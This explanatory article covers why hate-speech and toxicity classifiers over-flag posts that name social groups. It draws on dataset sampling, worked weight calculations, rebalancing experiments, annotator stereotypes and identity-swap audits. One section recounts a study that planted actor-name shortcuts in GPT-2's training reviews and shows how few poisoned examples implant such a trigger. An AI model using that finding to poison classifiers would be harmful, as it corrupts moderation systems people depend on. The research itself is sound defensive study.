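# Identity-term shortcuts in hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

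## What is an identity-term shortcut in a hate-speech classifier?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that identifies posts that attack people for belonging to a social group. Social networks and news sites use these classifiers to delete posts, hide them or send them to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates online. An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "Muslims", "women" or "immigrants". An identity-term shortcut is a common fault in which a classifier treats the word itself as a sign of hate, largely regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

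*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers with templates such as the dehumanising "[GROUP] are a pest" and the neutral "I live with two [GROUP]", filling the gap with seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants. One classifier, built on the language model BERT, flagged 91% of the dehumanising sentences as hateful, but also 79% of the neutral ones.

The same thing happens with real-world text. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) report in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* that their BERT classifier flagged both a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among black Africans and a post from the social network Gab that declares black people backward by nature.

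### From labelled posts to a verdict

To build a fine-tuned hate-speech classifier, developers collect posts and have annotators label each one. Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 Gab posts, 2,027 of which annotators had marked as hateful. The developers then take a language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text and train it further on the labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. With BERT, the program puts a special marker in front of each post, the network's layers gather information from all the words into that marker, and a small final layer turns this information into two numbers, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". Training adjusts the network so that these numbers match the annotators' labels as often as possible. The labels don't include the annotators' reasons, so if a group's name appears mostly in hateful posts, the name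 helps the network predict the label just as an insult would.

Many classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold above which a post counts as hateful. The score is often not a probability, though it looks like one. The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will shut down at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that its scores do not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are or how much annotators agree about it. Researchers nonetheless use ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to divide comments into "toxic" and "not toxic", often without reporting the threshold.

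The choice of threshold can determine whether anyone notices a shortcut. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors and gave each detector the threshold that worked best overall. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then flagged 87 correctly and 508 falsely. A typical falsely flagged text began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared when they went back to the earlier study's results, and they concluded that their own thresholds must have contributed to it. Presumably the group's name had also raised the scores in the earlier study, but the thresholds used there happened to hide the effect.

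A prompted classifier is a large language model that is asked in plain words whether a post is hate speech, usually with a definition attached, without first being fine-tuned on labelled posts. A moderator can change the definition by rewriting the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier has learned the definition its annotators applied and needs new labels to change it. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are trained for moderation but also take the policy as a prompt. A prompted model's verdict can still depend on which group a post names. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of four large language models, swapping only the group reversed the verdict on between 0.9% and 10.5% of hateful sentences, depending on the model.

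### Toxicity, hate speech and dehumanisation

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what the classifier is meant to detect, and people in this field often use "toxicity" and "hate speech" interchangeably.

Toxicity is a broader notion than hate speech because it need not involve a social group. Jigsaw's *How it Works* page for Perspective API defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) uses real comments such as "What a piece of human garbage" to show that a comment can be toxic without an identity term.

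Hate speech has to involve a group, but definitions differ on which groups count. Röttger and colleagues define it as abuse that attacks a protected group, or attacks individuals because they belong to one. They count groups defined by race, religion, national or ethnic origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, age, disability, pregnancy or familial status. The European Union's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Schäfer and colleagues quote, covers public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It doesn't list sex or sexual orientation, so a post calling women vermin is hate speech under Röttger and colleagues' definition but falls outside the code's wording. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

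*A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) defines dehumanisation as "the act of perceiving or treating people as less than human", a definition taken from the psychologists Haslam and Stratemeyer. Its components include moral disgust, extremely negative judgements of a group and the denial that its members can think, feel or act for themselves. Its most visible form is comparing people to vermin, disease or objects. Mendelsohn and colleagues single out the vermin metaphor because it played a prominent part in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and of Tutsis in Rwanda.

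Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, describe hate speech as what appears on the surface of a text and dehumanisation as an attitude underlying some hate speech. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. "I hate [GROUP]" is hate speech with no comparison in it, while their sample sentence "He's nothing more than dirt" turns a man into an object without attacking any group. Dehumanisation is also hard to identify consistently. Their two annotators reached an agreement of about 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so a classifier trained on such labels inherits considerable human uncertainty.

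### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as hateful. A false negative is a hateful text that it misses. The BERT classifier from the opening example made both kinds of error. Röttger and colleagues report its results as percentages, which work out to these counts:

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 140 dehumanising sentences | 128 | 12 (false negatives) |
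| 126 neutral sentences naming a group | 100 (false positives) | 26 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, here 128 out of 228, or 56%. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches, here 128 out of 140, or 91%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. For this classifier, F1 is 0.70.

On these two sets of sentences, the trained classifier does hardly better than a program that flags every sentence, which would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 53% and an F1 of 0.69. The classifier's precision is also higher here than it would be if hate were rarer, because about half of these sentences are hateful. If only one in ten posts naming a group were hateful, the same error rates would lower its precision to about 11%.

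A classifier can easily avoid false positives if recall doesn't matter. SiftNinja, a commercial product in the same test, flagged none of the neutral sentences but caught only 14 of the 140 dehumanising ones, for an F1 of 0.18. Perspective did far better than either, catching 138 of the dehumanising sentences and wrongly flagging 20 neutral ones. A classifier can therefore catch explicit attacks without a high rate of false positives on group names.

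### Why the name is necessary evidence but not sufficient

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, so relying on it fails when the data change. Identity terms fit this definition. In CivilComments, a large collection of annotated online comments, Schäfer and colleagues found identity terms in 61% of the toxic comments and 40% of the rest. A classifier can therefore predict toxicity somewhat better by using these terms, even though they are not what makes any of the comments toxic.

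It would be tempting to conclude that the name is noise and that a good classifier should ignore it. Under most definitions of hate speech that is wrong. "Artists are parasites", a HateCheck test sentence, is not hate speech, and "Immigrants are parasites" is. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, who label the parts of a post separately, explain the difference: the sentence about artists has a target, meaning the person, group or thing under attack, and it has a dehumanising comparison, but it mentions no protected characteristic. The insult is identical in both sentences. Only the name settles which of them counts. (Both may well be toxic, which is one reason to keep the definitions apart.)

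Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, turned this into something measurable. Their example is "I hate women". Change the last word to "oranges" and the sentence stops being hate speech, so the name is necessary. Keep "women" and change everything else, and the result should usually be harmless, so the name is not sufficient. For a given classifier they define two probabilities:

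- The necessity of a word is the probability that a flagged text loses its flag when something else replaces the word.
- The sufficiency of a word is the probability that a similar but unflagged text gains a flag when the word goes into it.

To estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency, the researchers blanked out parts of a hateful sentence and had a language model fill the gaps, about a hundred times for each word. The blanks always included the word being tested when they measured necessity, and never included it when they measured sufficiency. The language model was trained only on harmless posts, because otherwise it might have completed a sentence about Muslims with new abuse, and flagging that sentence would have been correct.

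They ran the procedure on six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either "hate" or broader "abuse" labels. For the classifier trained on Reddit posts with hate labels, the word "Muslims" had a necessity of 0.97, and the classifier flagged only 2% of attacks on unprotected groups such as artists. It had correctly learned that hate speech must target a protected group. But the word's sufficiency was 0.88, and the classifier flagged 82% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims. The identity-term shortcut is this mistake of treating necessary evidence as if it were sufficient.

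The six classifiers flagged between 22% and 96% of harmless mentions of Muslims, and between 2% and 42% of harmless mentions of women. The classifier with the lowest sufficiency for "Muslims", 0.41, also made the fewest such errors. Relying too little on the group's name causes different errors. A classifier trained on tweets labelled for abuse had the lowest necessity scores, and it flagged 37% of complaints about objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower".

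Under the definitions, hate speech must attack a protected group, but it doesn't have to use the group's ordinary name. A writer can use a slur instead, or rank people's worth by the melanin in their skin.

### Who bears the errors

The most obvious harm is the removal of harmless speech by and about the groups that hate speech attacks. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. To find out which words caused such errors, the researchers masked many combinations of words in the wrongly flagged texts and averaged how much each word added to the score. Across the services, "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that raised the score most. Many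 of the wrongly flagged texts were plain descriptions, and others were replies to hate or slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

People who respond to hate speech are particularly at risk of being wrongly flagged, since they often have to repeat it. Röttger and colleagues tested sentences like "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and the BERT classifier from the table correctly labeled 27% of them as non-hateful. Classifier errors can also affect language models. Developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this removes a disproportionate amount of writing by and about LGBTQ people.

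The other harm is missed hate speech. A classifier that relies on the names of frequently attacked groups has less evidence to use when a post targets a group rarely mentioned in its training data or names no group. Schäfer and colleagues expect it to miss more of these attacks. The commercial audit's results are consistent with this for posts that name no group. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hate expressed without slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless texts and missed 75% of the hateful ones.

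The shortcut does not fully explain that figure. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. The auditors sorted a sample of the hateful texts the services missed by hand, and attributed 8% to 15% of these misses to an unfamiliar way of referring to the group and 19% to 28% to hate that was only implied. Friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered scores and helped hateful texts pass.

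## Why does training data that attacks particular groups teach a model their names?

Hate speech is rare, so researchers look for it where they expect to find it, and they collect many attacks on a few groups but very few ordinary remarks about them. In that data, a group's name predicts hate, so a classifier trained to match the labels learns to rely on the name. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still gives this explanation, which researchers at Jigsaw had tested by 2017.

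### Hate is rare, so researchers go looking for it

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how rare hate is on Twitter. They drew a representative sample of 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly on one day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers label them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

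At that rate, a team would have to label about 700,000 random tweets to find as many hateful examples as Kennedy and colleagues had in their training set. Kennedy's team needed only about 24,000 posts because they sampled Gab, a network popular with the far right. About 8% of those posts were hateful, nearly thirty times the rate on Twitter, though the two teams' definitions of hate differ somewhat.

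Dataset creators search by keyword more often than they sample a hostile network. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language. For 73 of them, the creators searched for particular words or hashtags. For 26, they collected what people wrote to pages or accounts likely to attract abuse, and for 25, they collected what particular users wrote. Many combined several methods.

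All of these methods tend to leave out harmless sentences that mention the group. A search for insults finds a harmless sentence about Muslims only if it also contains an insult. On a hostile forum, few people mention Muslims in passing while talking about work or food. Few of these sentences reach the annotators, so the classifier has almost no training examples in which the name appears and the correct label is "not hate".

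Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely used datasets labelled for abuse in general, including personal insults. Three were close to random samples, with extra abuse added. The creators of the other three had chosen topics or search words likely to turn up abuse. In one of these, 14% of the posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In another, made from Facebook posts, even common Arabic personal names such as Nahid strongly predicted abuse.

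The clearest evidence that sampling is responsible involves the word "football", which has nothing to do with any group. The third dataset contained 16,165 tweets, many of them about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in it included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", whereas those in a nearly random sample of tweets were swear words and insults. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the football-heavy dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football and sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, when at most 5% were. No widespread prejudice links football to hate, so the classifier must have picked up the link from the way the tweets were collected.

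Standard tests hide this shortcut. Researchers normally test a classifier on a held-out part of its dataset, and the shortcut works there too because those posts came from the same searches. On its own dataset, the football classifier had an F1 of about 80%, which is surprisingly high given that more than half of the abusive tweets contained no recognisably abusive word. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topical words such as "football" from the data, F1 fell to 75%. A classifier trained on the football-heavy tweets scored between 53% and 62% on the other five datasets. Differences between platforms and labelling rules must account for some of that drop. But a classifier trained on the nearly random tweets reached 85% on comments from Wikipedia, so changing platforms need not lower the score so much.

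A single account also wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the same dataset, so a classifier could score well at detecting racism by recognising one person's usual subjects and phrases.

In more recent datasets, the share of toxic texts still varies between groups. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), about 47% of the texts that people labelled were toxic, but the share was 75% among texts about Black people and 33% among texts about Native Americans. A dataset can therefore be nearly balanced overall without being balanced for each group.

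### How the imbalance becomes a weight

Training turns these proportions into a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hateful. A group's name occurs in 200 of the posts, and 120 of those are hateful.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Odds of hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the name | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Posts without the name | 380 | 9,420 | 0.04 |

The simplest classifier that can learn from this table is a logistic regression with one feature, *x*, which is 1 if the post contains the name and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes a score *b* + *wx*, where *w* is the weight of the name, and converts it into a probability of hate, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wx*)). Training adjusts *b* and *w* to minimise the average loss. The loss on a post is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

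At the minimum, the predicted probability matches the actual share of hate, both for posts with the name (60%) and for posts without it (3.9%). Converting these probabilities back into scores gives:

- *b* = ln(380 / 9,420) ≈ −3.2
- *b* + *w* = ln(120 / 80) ≈ 0.4
- *w* ≈ 0.4 − (−3.2) = 3.6

The weight is the log-odds of hate with the name minus the log-odds without it. A weight of 3.6 means the name multiplies the odds of hate by about 37.

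With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags all 200 posts that contain the name and no others. It makes 460 errors, of which 80 are false positives and 380 are false negatives. A program that never flags anything makes 500 errors, so the shortcut improves accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4%, even though the classifier has learned nothing about what makes a post hateful.

The name gets a positive weight if hate is more common in posts with the name than in posts without it, even if most posts with the name aren't hateful. If only 40 of the 200 posts with the name were hateful, and the total number of hateful posts were still 500, the weight would be about 1.6. Because hate is a small part of the dataset, even a modest share of hateful mentions is enough.

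One way to remove the weight is to add harmless posts that contain the name. The dataset has 120 hateful posts with the name and 80 harmless ones. Bringing the odds with the name down to 0.04 would take about 2,980 harmless posts, or about 2,900 more. After 40 additions, the name on its own no longer pushes the probability above 50%, but its weight is still 3.2, so one more mildly suspicious word can push a harmless post above the threshold. Each doubling of the number of harmless posts lowers the weight by only about 0.7, so each further reduction takes more posts than the last.

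The numbers in the example are not extreme. Wiegand and colleagues counted 256 mentions of "Jew", and if each was in a separate post, the same formula gives the word a weight of about 3.7.

Classifiers use every word in a post, so an insult can take some of the weight that would otherwise go to the group's name. How much it takes depends on how well the words other than the name predict the labels. Insults vary a lot and some hateful posts contain none, while the name recurs in many posts. In the three datasets that Wiegand and colleagues considered most biased, about half to two thirds of the abusive posts contained no word from a list of abusive terms. In posts like these, the name may be the most consistent clue.

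Names keep high weights even when a model can also use other words. Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all the words in their Gab posts and found 25 identity words among its strongest features, including "muslim", "homosexual" and "black". They collected this list so they could penalise a neural network for relying on such words. They also measured how much each word raised the hate score of their BERT classifier, averaged over many different surrounding words. The twenty words that raised it most included "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". They also included "nitrous", presumably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and this one begins like a slur.

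### Adding harmless examples to Wikipedia comments

If the imbalance causes the shortcut, correcting the imbalance should weaken it. Dixon, Li and colleagues tested this at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They had trained toxicity classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and had noticed that early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

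They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each one occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is an estimate of how many of the comments with each term were toxic. It assumes that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test data.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
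| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

Among comments by Wikipedia's editors, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "black" was only slightly more common and "atheist" slightly less. The editors evidently used "gay" as an insult much more often than they discussed gay people.

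Dixon and colleagues took the terms with the largest imbalances and added harmless text containing them until the proportion of toxic examples for each term matched the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. The added text came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless so that they didn't have to label every addition. They checked 1,000 of the additions and found that 99.5% were harmless.

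They added 4,620 texts in total. Using the calculation from the earlier example, "gay" alone would need a little over 3,000, so that one word probably accounted for most of the additions.

The researchers then compared three versions of the same network. They trained the baseline on the original comments, the balanced version on the comments plus the 4,620 chosen texts, and a control on the comments plus 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times because results vary between training runs. To test the versions, they inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am [GROUP]" and "I hate all [GROUP]", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

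Their main measure adds up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the rate over all the sentences: Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, where *t* is a term. A total of zero would mean harmless sentences were equally likely to be flagged whichever group they named. They calculated the same total for false negatives. The last row of the table gives the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, measured on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

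| | Baseline | Random texts added | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Unevenness of false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ranking of ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Balancing reduced the unevenness of false positives by 29%, while adding random text did not reduce it. This is good evidence for the causal account, because the three versions had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. The random-text control also rules out that more data, or more encyclopaedic prose, alone produced the improvement. The larger effect was on false positives, as one would expect from adding only harmless examples. The classifier remained about as good at ranking ordinary comments.

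The remedy was far from complete, and false-positive rates still differed between terms. One likely reason is that encyclopaedia articles differ in style from comments, so a network could learn that "gay" is harmless in an article about gay rights and still treat it as suspicious in conversation. The measure of these differences would also give a perfect zero to a classifier that flagged every harmless sentence, whatever the group. The balanced version didn't do this, since its score for ranking the template sentences also improved, from 0.952 to 0.960.

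Template sentences are artificial, so the team later built a test from real comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to label the identities that a large set of online comments referred to, then used the comments to find biases in public models.

Researchers can also test a trained network directly by changing the text instead of the training data, since a network doesn't necessarily use every association in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, and kept those with a statistical link to a label. They then had another language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. In a task about whether one sentence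 follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while a related network, RoBERTa, relied on only six, although both had the same training data.

### How few examples a shortcut needs

Hate-speech datasets are poorly suited to measuring how much exposure a network needs to learn a shortcut, because nobody controls how often a group's name appears or what surrounds it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) deliberately created a shortcut in film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, altering a small part of a training set of 24,862 reviews. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. An actor's name is not evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film, so any effect of the name had to come from the planted association.

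The effect was already strong when the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72 reviews. GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews that named their original actor, but only 54% when that name was replaced with the actor associated with negative reviews. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 33% when the name was replaced with the actor associated with positive reviews.

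When the name appeared in 1% of the reviews, GPT-2 relied on it almost completely and misclassified every review in which the name suggested the wrong label. Even when the name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, or about 25, it had a significant effect.

The association didn't have to be perfect either. The researchers define a shortcut's purity as the share of reviews naming an actor that have the expected label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

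These numbers are worrying for hate-speech datasets, where a name can be both more frequent and more informative. In the earlier example, the group's name occurs in 2% of the posts. Its purity is only 60%, but purity has to be compared with how common the label is overall. Half of the film reviews were positive, so a purity of 80% multiplies the odds of the expected label by 4. Only 5% of the posts are hateful, so the group's name multiplies the odds of hate by 37.

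Eshuijs and colleagues also traced where in the network the shortcut operates. They ran GPT-2 on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name, copied the internal signals of individual components from one run into the other, and checked which copies changed the verdict. Two parts of the network turned out to matter most:

1. At the position of the name, the network's first feed-forward layer (a part that processes each word separately) appears to retrieve what GPT-2 has learned about that actor.
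2. Near the end of the network, a few attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, move this information to the position where GPT-2 produces its answer. What they add there pushes directly towards "positive" or "negative".

The researchers call these components label heads. Copying only this pathway from the run with the planted name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews, so other components must contribute too. When the researchers switched off the label heads, the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from about 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors barely changed.

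They interpret this as a premature decision, in which the name produces evidence for a label before the network has processed the rest of the text. If group names work the same way, a friendly sentence about a group would have to outweigh a push towards "hate" from the name alone. But the experiment tested only actors' names in GPT-2, which reads from left to right. BERT uses the words on both sides of a name at once, so the pathway could be different in that model.

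### Annotators' stereotypes

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct, but people assign them, and their views of a group can affect what they count as an attack on it. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examines this in three studies. It draws on a theory from social psychology that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth (whether a group seems friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether it seems capable).

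In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and women, on warmth and competence. They then labelled 56 Gab posts about these groups, all of which the original annotators had disagreed on. Each extra point a participant gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with about 3% more hate labels for posts about that group and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth made no significant difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained annotators are more ready to protect groups they respect, and may not label attacks on other groups as hate.

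This would make a shortcut weaker for groups that people consider incompetent, because some attacks on them would be labeled "not hate". The second study found the opposite pattern in an actual training set, the Gab corpus that Kennedy and colleagues had worked with, which 18 trained annotators had labeled. The researchers estimated the stereotype of each group by measuring how close the word vector for its name was to the vectors for words about warmth and competence. Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent how words are used, in this case in English Wikipedia. Posts that named groups with low competence scores were more likely to have a majority label of hate, and annotators disagreed about them more.

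The study can't distinguish between two explanations. The annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training may have made them especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. But Gab's users may also attack those groups more, in which case the labels are right and the imbalance comes from sampling. The first study is therefore better evidence that stereotypes affect labels, though the effect it found on the number of hate labels was small.

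In the third study, Davani and colleagues trained classifiers a hundred times, each time on a different random 80% of the posts in the corpus, and counted the errors for each group's name. BERT's false-positive ratio averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual" and several other terms. Names with lower warmth and competence scores had more false positives in all three types of classifier tested. There was no consistent pattern for false negatives.

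### Associations from pretraining

If a network's pretraining text often mentions a group alongside crime or illness, the network may already represent the group's name similarly to those subjects. Once the network learns during fine-tuning that words for crime and disease predict hate, the name could acquire some of the same weight, even if it doesn't occur in many hateful posts. Davani and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a link between phrases about disabled people and negative words.

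The study's results suggest that pretraining contributes something, though perhaps less than the labelled posts do. One of the three classifiers was a support vector machine, which worked from word counts and had no pretraining. Its false positives followed the same stereotypes, so the labelled posts must be enough to produce the pattern. The link with competence was stronger in BERT and RoBERTa, as one would expect if pretraining added to it. But these networks differ from a support vector machine in many other ways, and the study covered only one English corpus.

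In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3, a pretrained language model from Google, to detect toxicity in CivilComments. They divided the training into ten stretches and estimated how much the updates in each had strengthened the link between the model's output and the mention of a group. Eight stretches had strengthened the link and two had weakened it. The link became weaker when they retrained the model without the three stretches that had strengthened it most, and stronger when they left out the two that had weakened it.

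At least part of the shortcut in Gemma-3 therefore comes from identifiable parts of the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how strongly the model associated group names with toxicity before fine-tuning, so it is still unknown how much of the shortcut comes from pretraining.

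## How strongly do current classifiers react to a group's name alone?

The most direct way to measure the effect of a group's name is an identity swap, which changes the name and nothing else. If a classifier flags "I hate immigrants" but not "I hate women", the name must have caused the difference. Both sentences attack a protected group and should get the same label, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

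Swapping one group's name for another only shows differences in how a classifier scores the names. A classifier that raised its score by the same amount for every group would pass this test, even if it flagged every friendly remark about them. To detect that problem, researchers also have to measure how often the classifier flags harmless sentences that name a group.

### HateCheck and the classifiers of 2020

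Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck allows both measurements. It contains 3,728 short sentences, most of them made from templates. The seven groups it covers are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The sentences test 29 abilities, which the researchers chose after reviewing earlier work and interviewing people at civil society organisations. Eighteen involve hateful sentences, including threats, questions ("Why is it that all [GROUP] are repulsive?") and negated praise ("[GROUP] lives do not matter"). The other 11 involve harmless sentences that look like hate, such as "No [GROUP] deserves to die".

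According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the fine-tuned BERT classifiers of the time flagged neutral mentions of a group, and they also missed attacks on women about twice as often as attacks on other groups. Perspective made fewer errors. In Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the results, it showed no systematic bias against any one group but had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate.

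Those scores are now out of date. In September 2026, four large language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task all reached a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on harmless ones. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on some of its sentences, which would inflate their scores.

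HateCheck's sentences are also simpler than real posts. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate more varied sentences for the same seven groups and 24 of the 29 abilities. A template can only insult every group in the same way, whereas the generated sentences included descriptions of immigrants as a drain on the economy and trans people as mentally ill. A second model checked whether each sentence fitted its intended label and type, and 4,731 of 5,874 passed. Crowdworkers judged a sample of the sentences that passed and agreed with the intended label for 93% of them.

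The researchers compared the two test suites on HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. Its accuracy was clearly lower on the new sentences for 10 of the 13 hateful types. On harmless sentences, it more often did worse on the old HateCheck templates. Its average score for harmless sentences was 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on the new suite. For this classifier, at least, testing with the templates underestimated missed hate and overestimated false positives.

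### Which names raise the score

In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) used identity swaps to measure how far each group's name moves a classifier's score. They took 333 HateCheck templates without slurs, filled each one with each of the seven groups in turn, and subtracted the template's median score from the score of each version. For example, if a template's median was 0.60 and the version about Muslims scored 0.73, the shift for Muslims was 0.13. They then averaged each group's shifts over all the templates.

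The test covered five classifiers: HateBERT, Perspective's "identity attack" score, two sizes of the guard model Llama Guard 3, and ToxDect-roberta, a toxicity classifier whose developers had tried to make it less dependent on particular words and dialects. All five gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest shift, 33.9 percentage points for Black people. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model had smaller shifts than the 1-billion-parameter one.

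The baseline is the median of seven groups, so a positive shift means a higher score than for a typical group. It doesn't show how much the score would differ if the sentence named no group.

The shifts line up with how much hate each classifier catches. The table gives each classifier's recall on GPT-HateCheck, group by group.

| | Women | Disabled people | Immigrants | Trans people | Black people | Gay people | Muslims |
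|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxDect-roberta | 25% | 23% | 36% | 35% | 96% | 81% | 97% |
| HateBERT | 59% | 61% | 76% | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Perspective | 62% | 55% | 58% | 85% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% | 76% | 81% | 83% | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 83% | 93% | 79% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Every classifier caught at least 81% of the attacks on Black people, gay people and Muslims, but none caught more than 83% of the attacks on women. The larger Llama Guard model closed most of the gap for disabled people but not for women or immigrants. Harmless sentences made up 12% of those it flagged about Black people, compared with at most 1% for any other group.

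GPT-3.5 wrote different sentences for each group, so some attacks may have been harder to recognise. But the name itself seems to account for a good part of the gap for Perspective. When Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from Perspective's scores, its recall rose from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, while its precision fell by only two or three points. The same subtraction barely changed the results of Llama Guard or ToxDect-roberta, because nearly all of their scores are close to 0 or 1.

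### Anger and swearing as other false signals

Besides a group's name, negative emotion can make a harmless post look hateful to a classifier. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o label the main emotion that each GPT-HateCheck sentence expressed towards the group. Harmless sentences can express negative emotions, for instance when someone condemns discrimination or is sad about it. HateBERT flagged 68% of the harmless sentences with a negative emotion, but only 9% of those with a positive one. The shares were 17% and 5% for Perspective, and 6% and 2% for the larger Llama Guard model. The emotion labels contain some mistakes, but HateBERT's gap is too large for them to explain.

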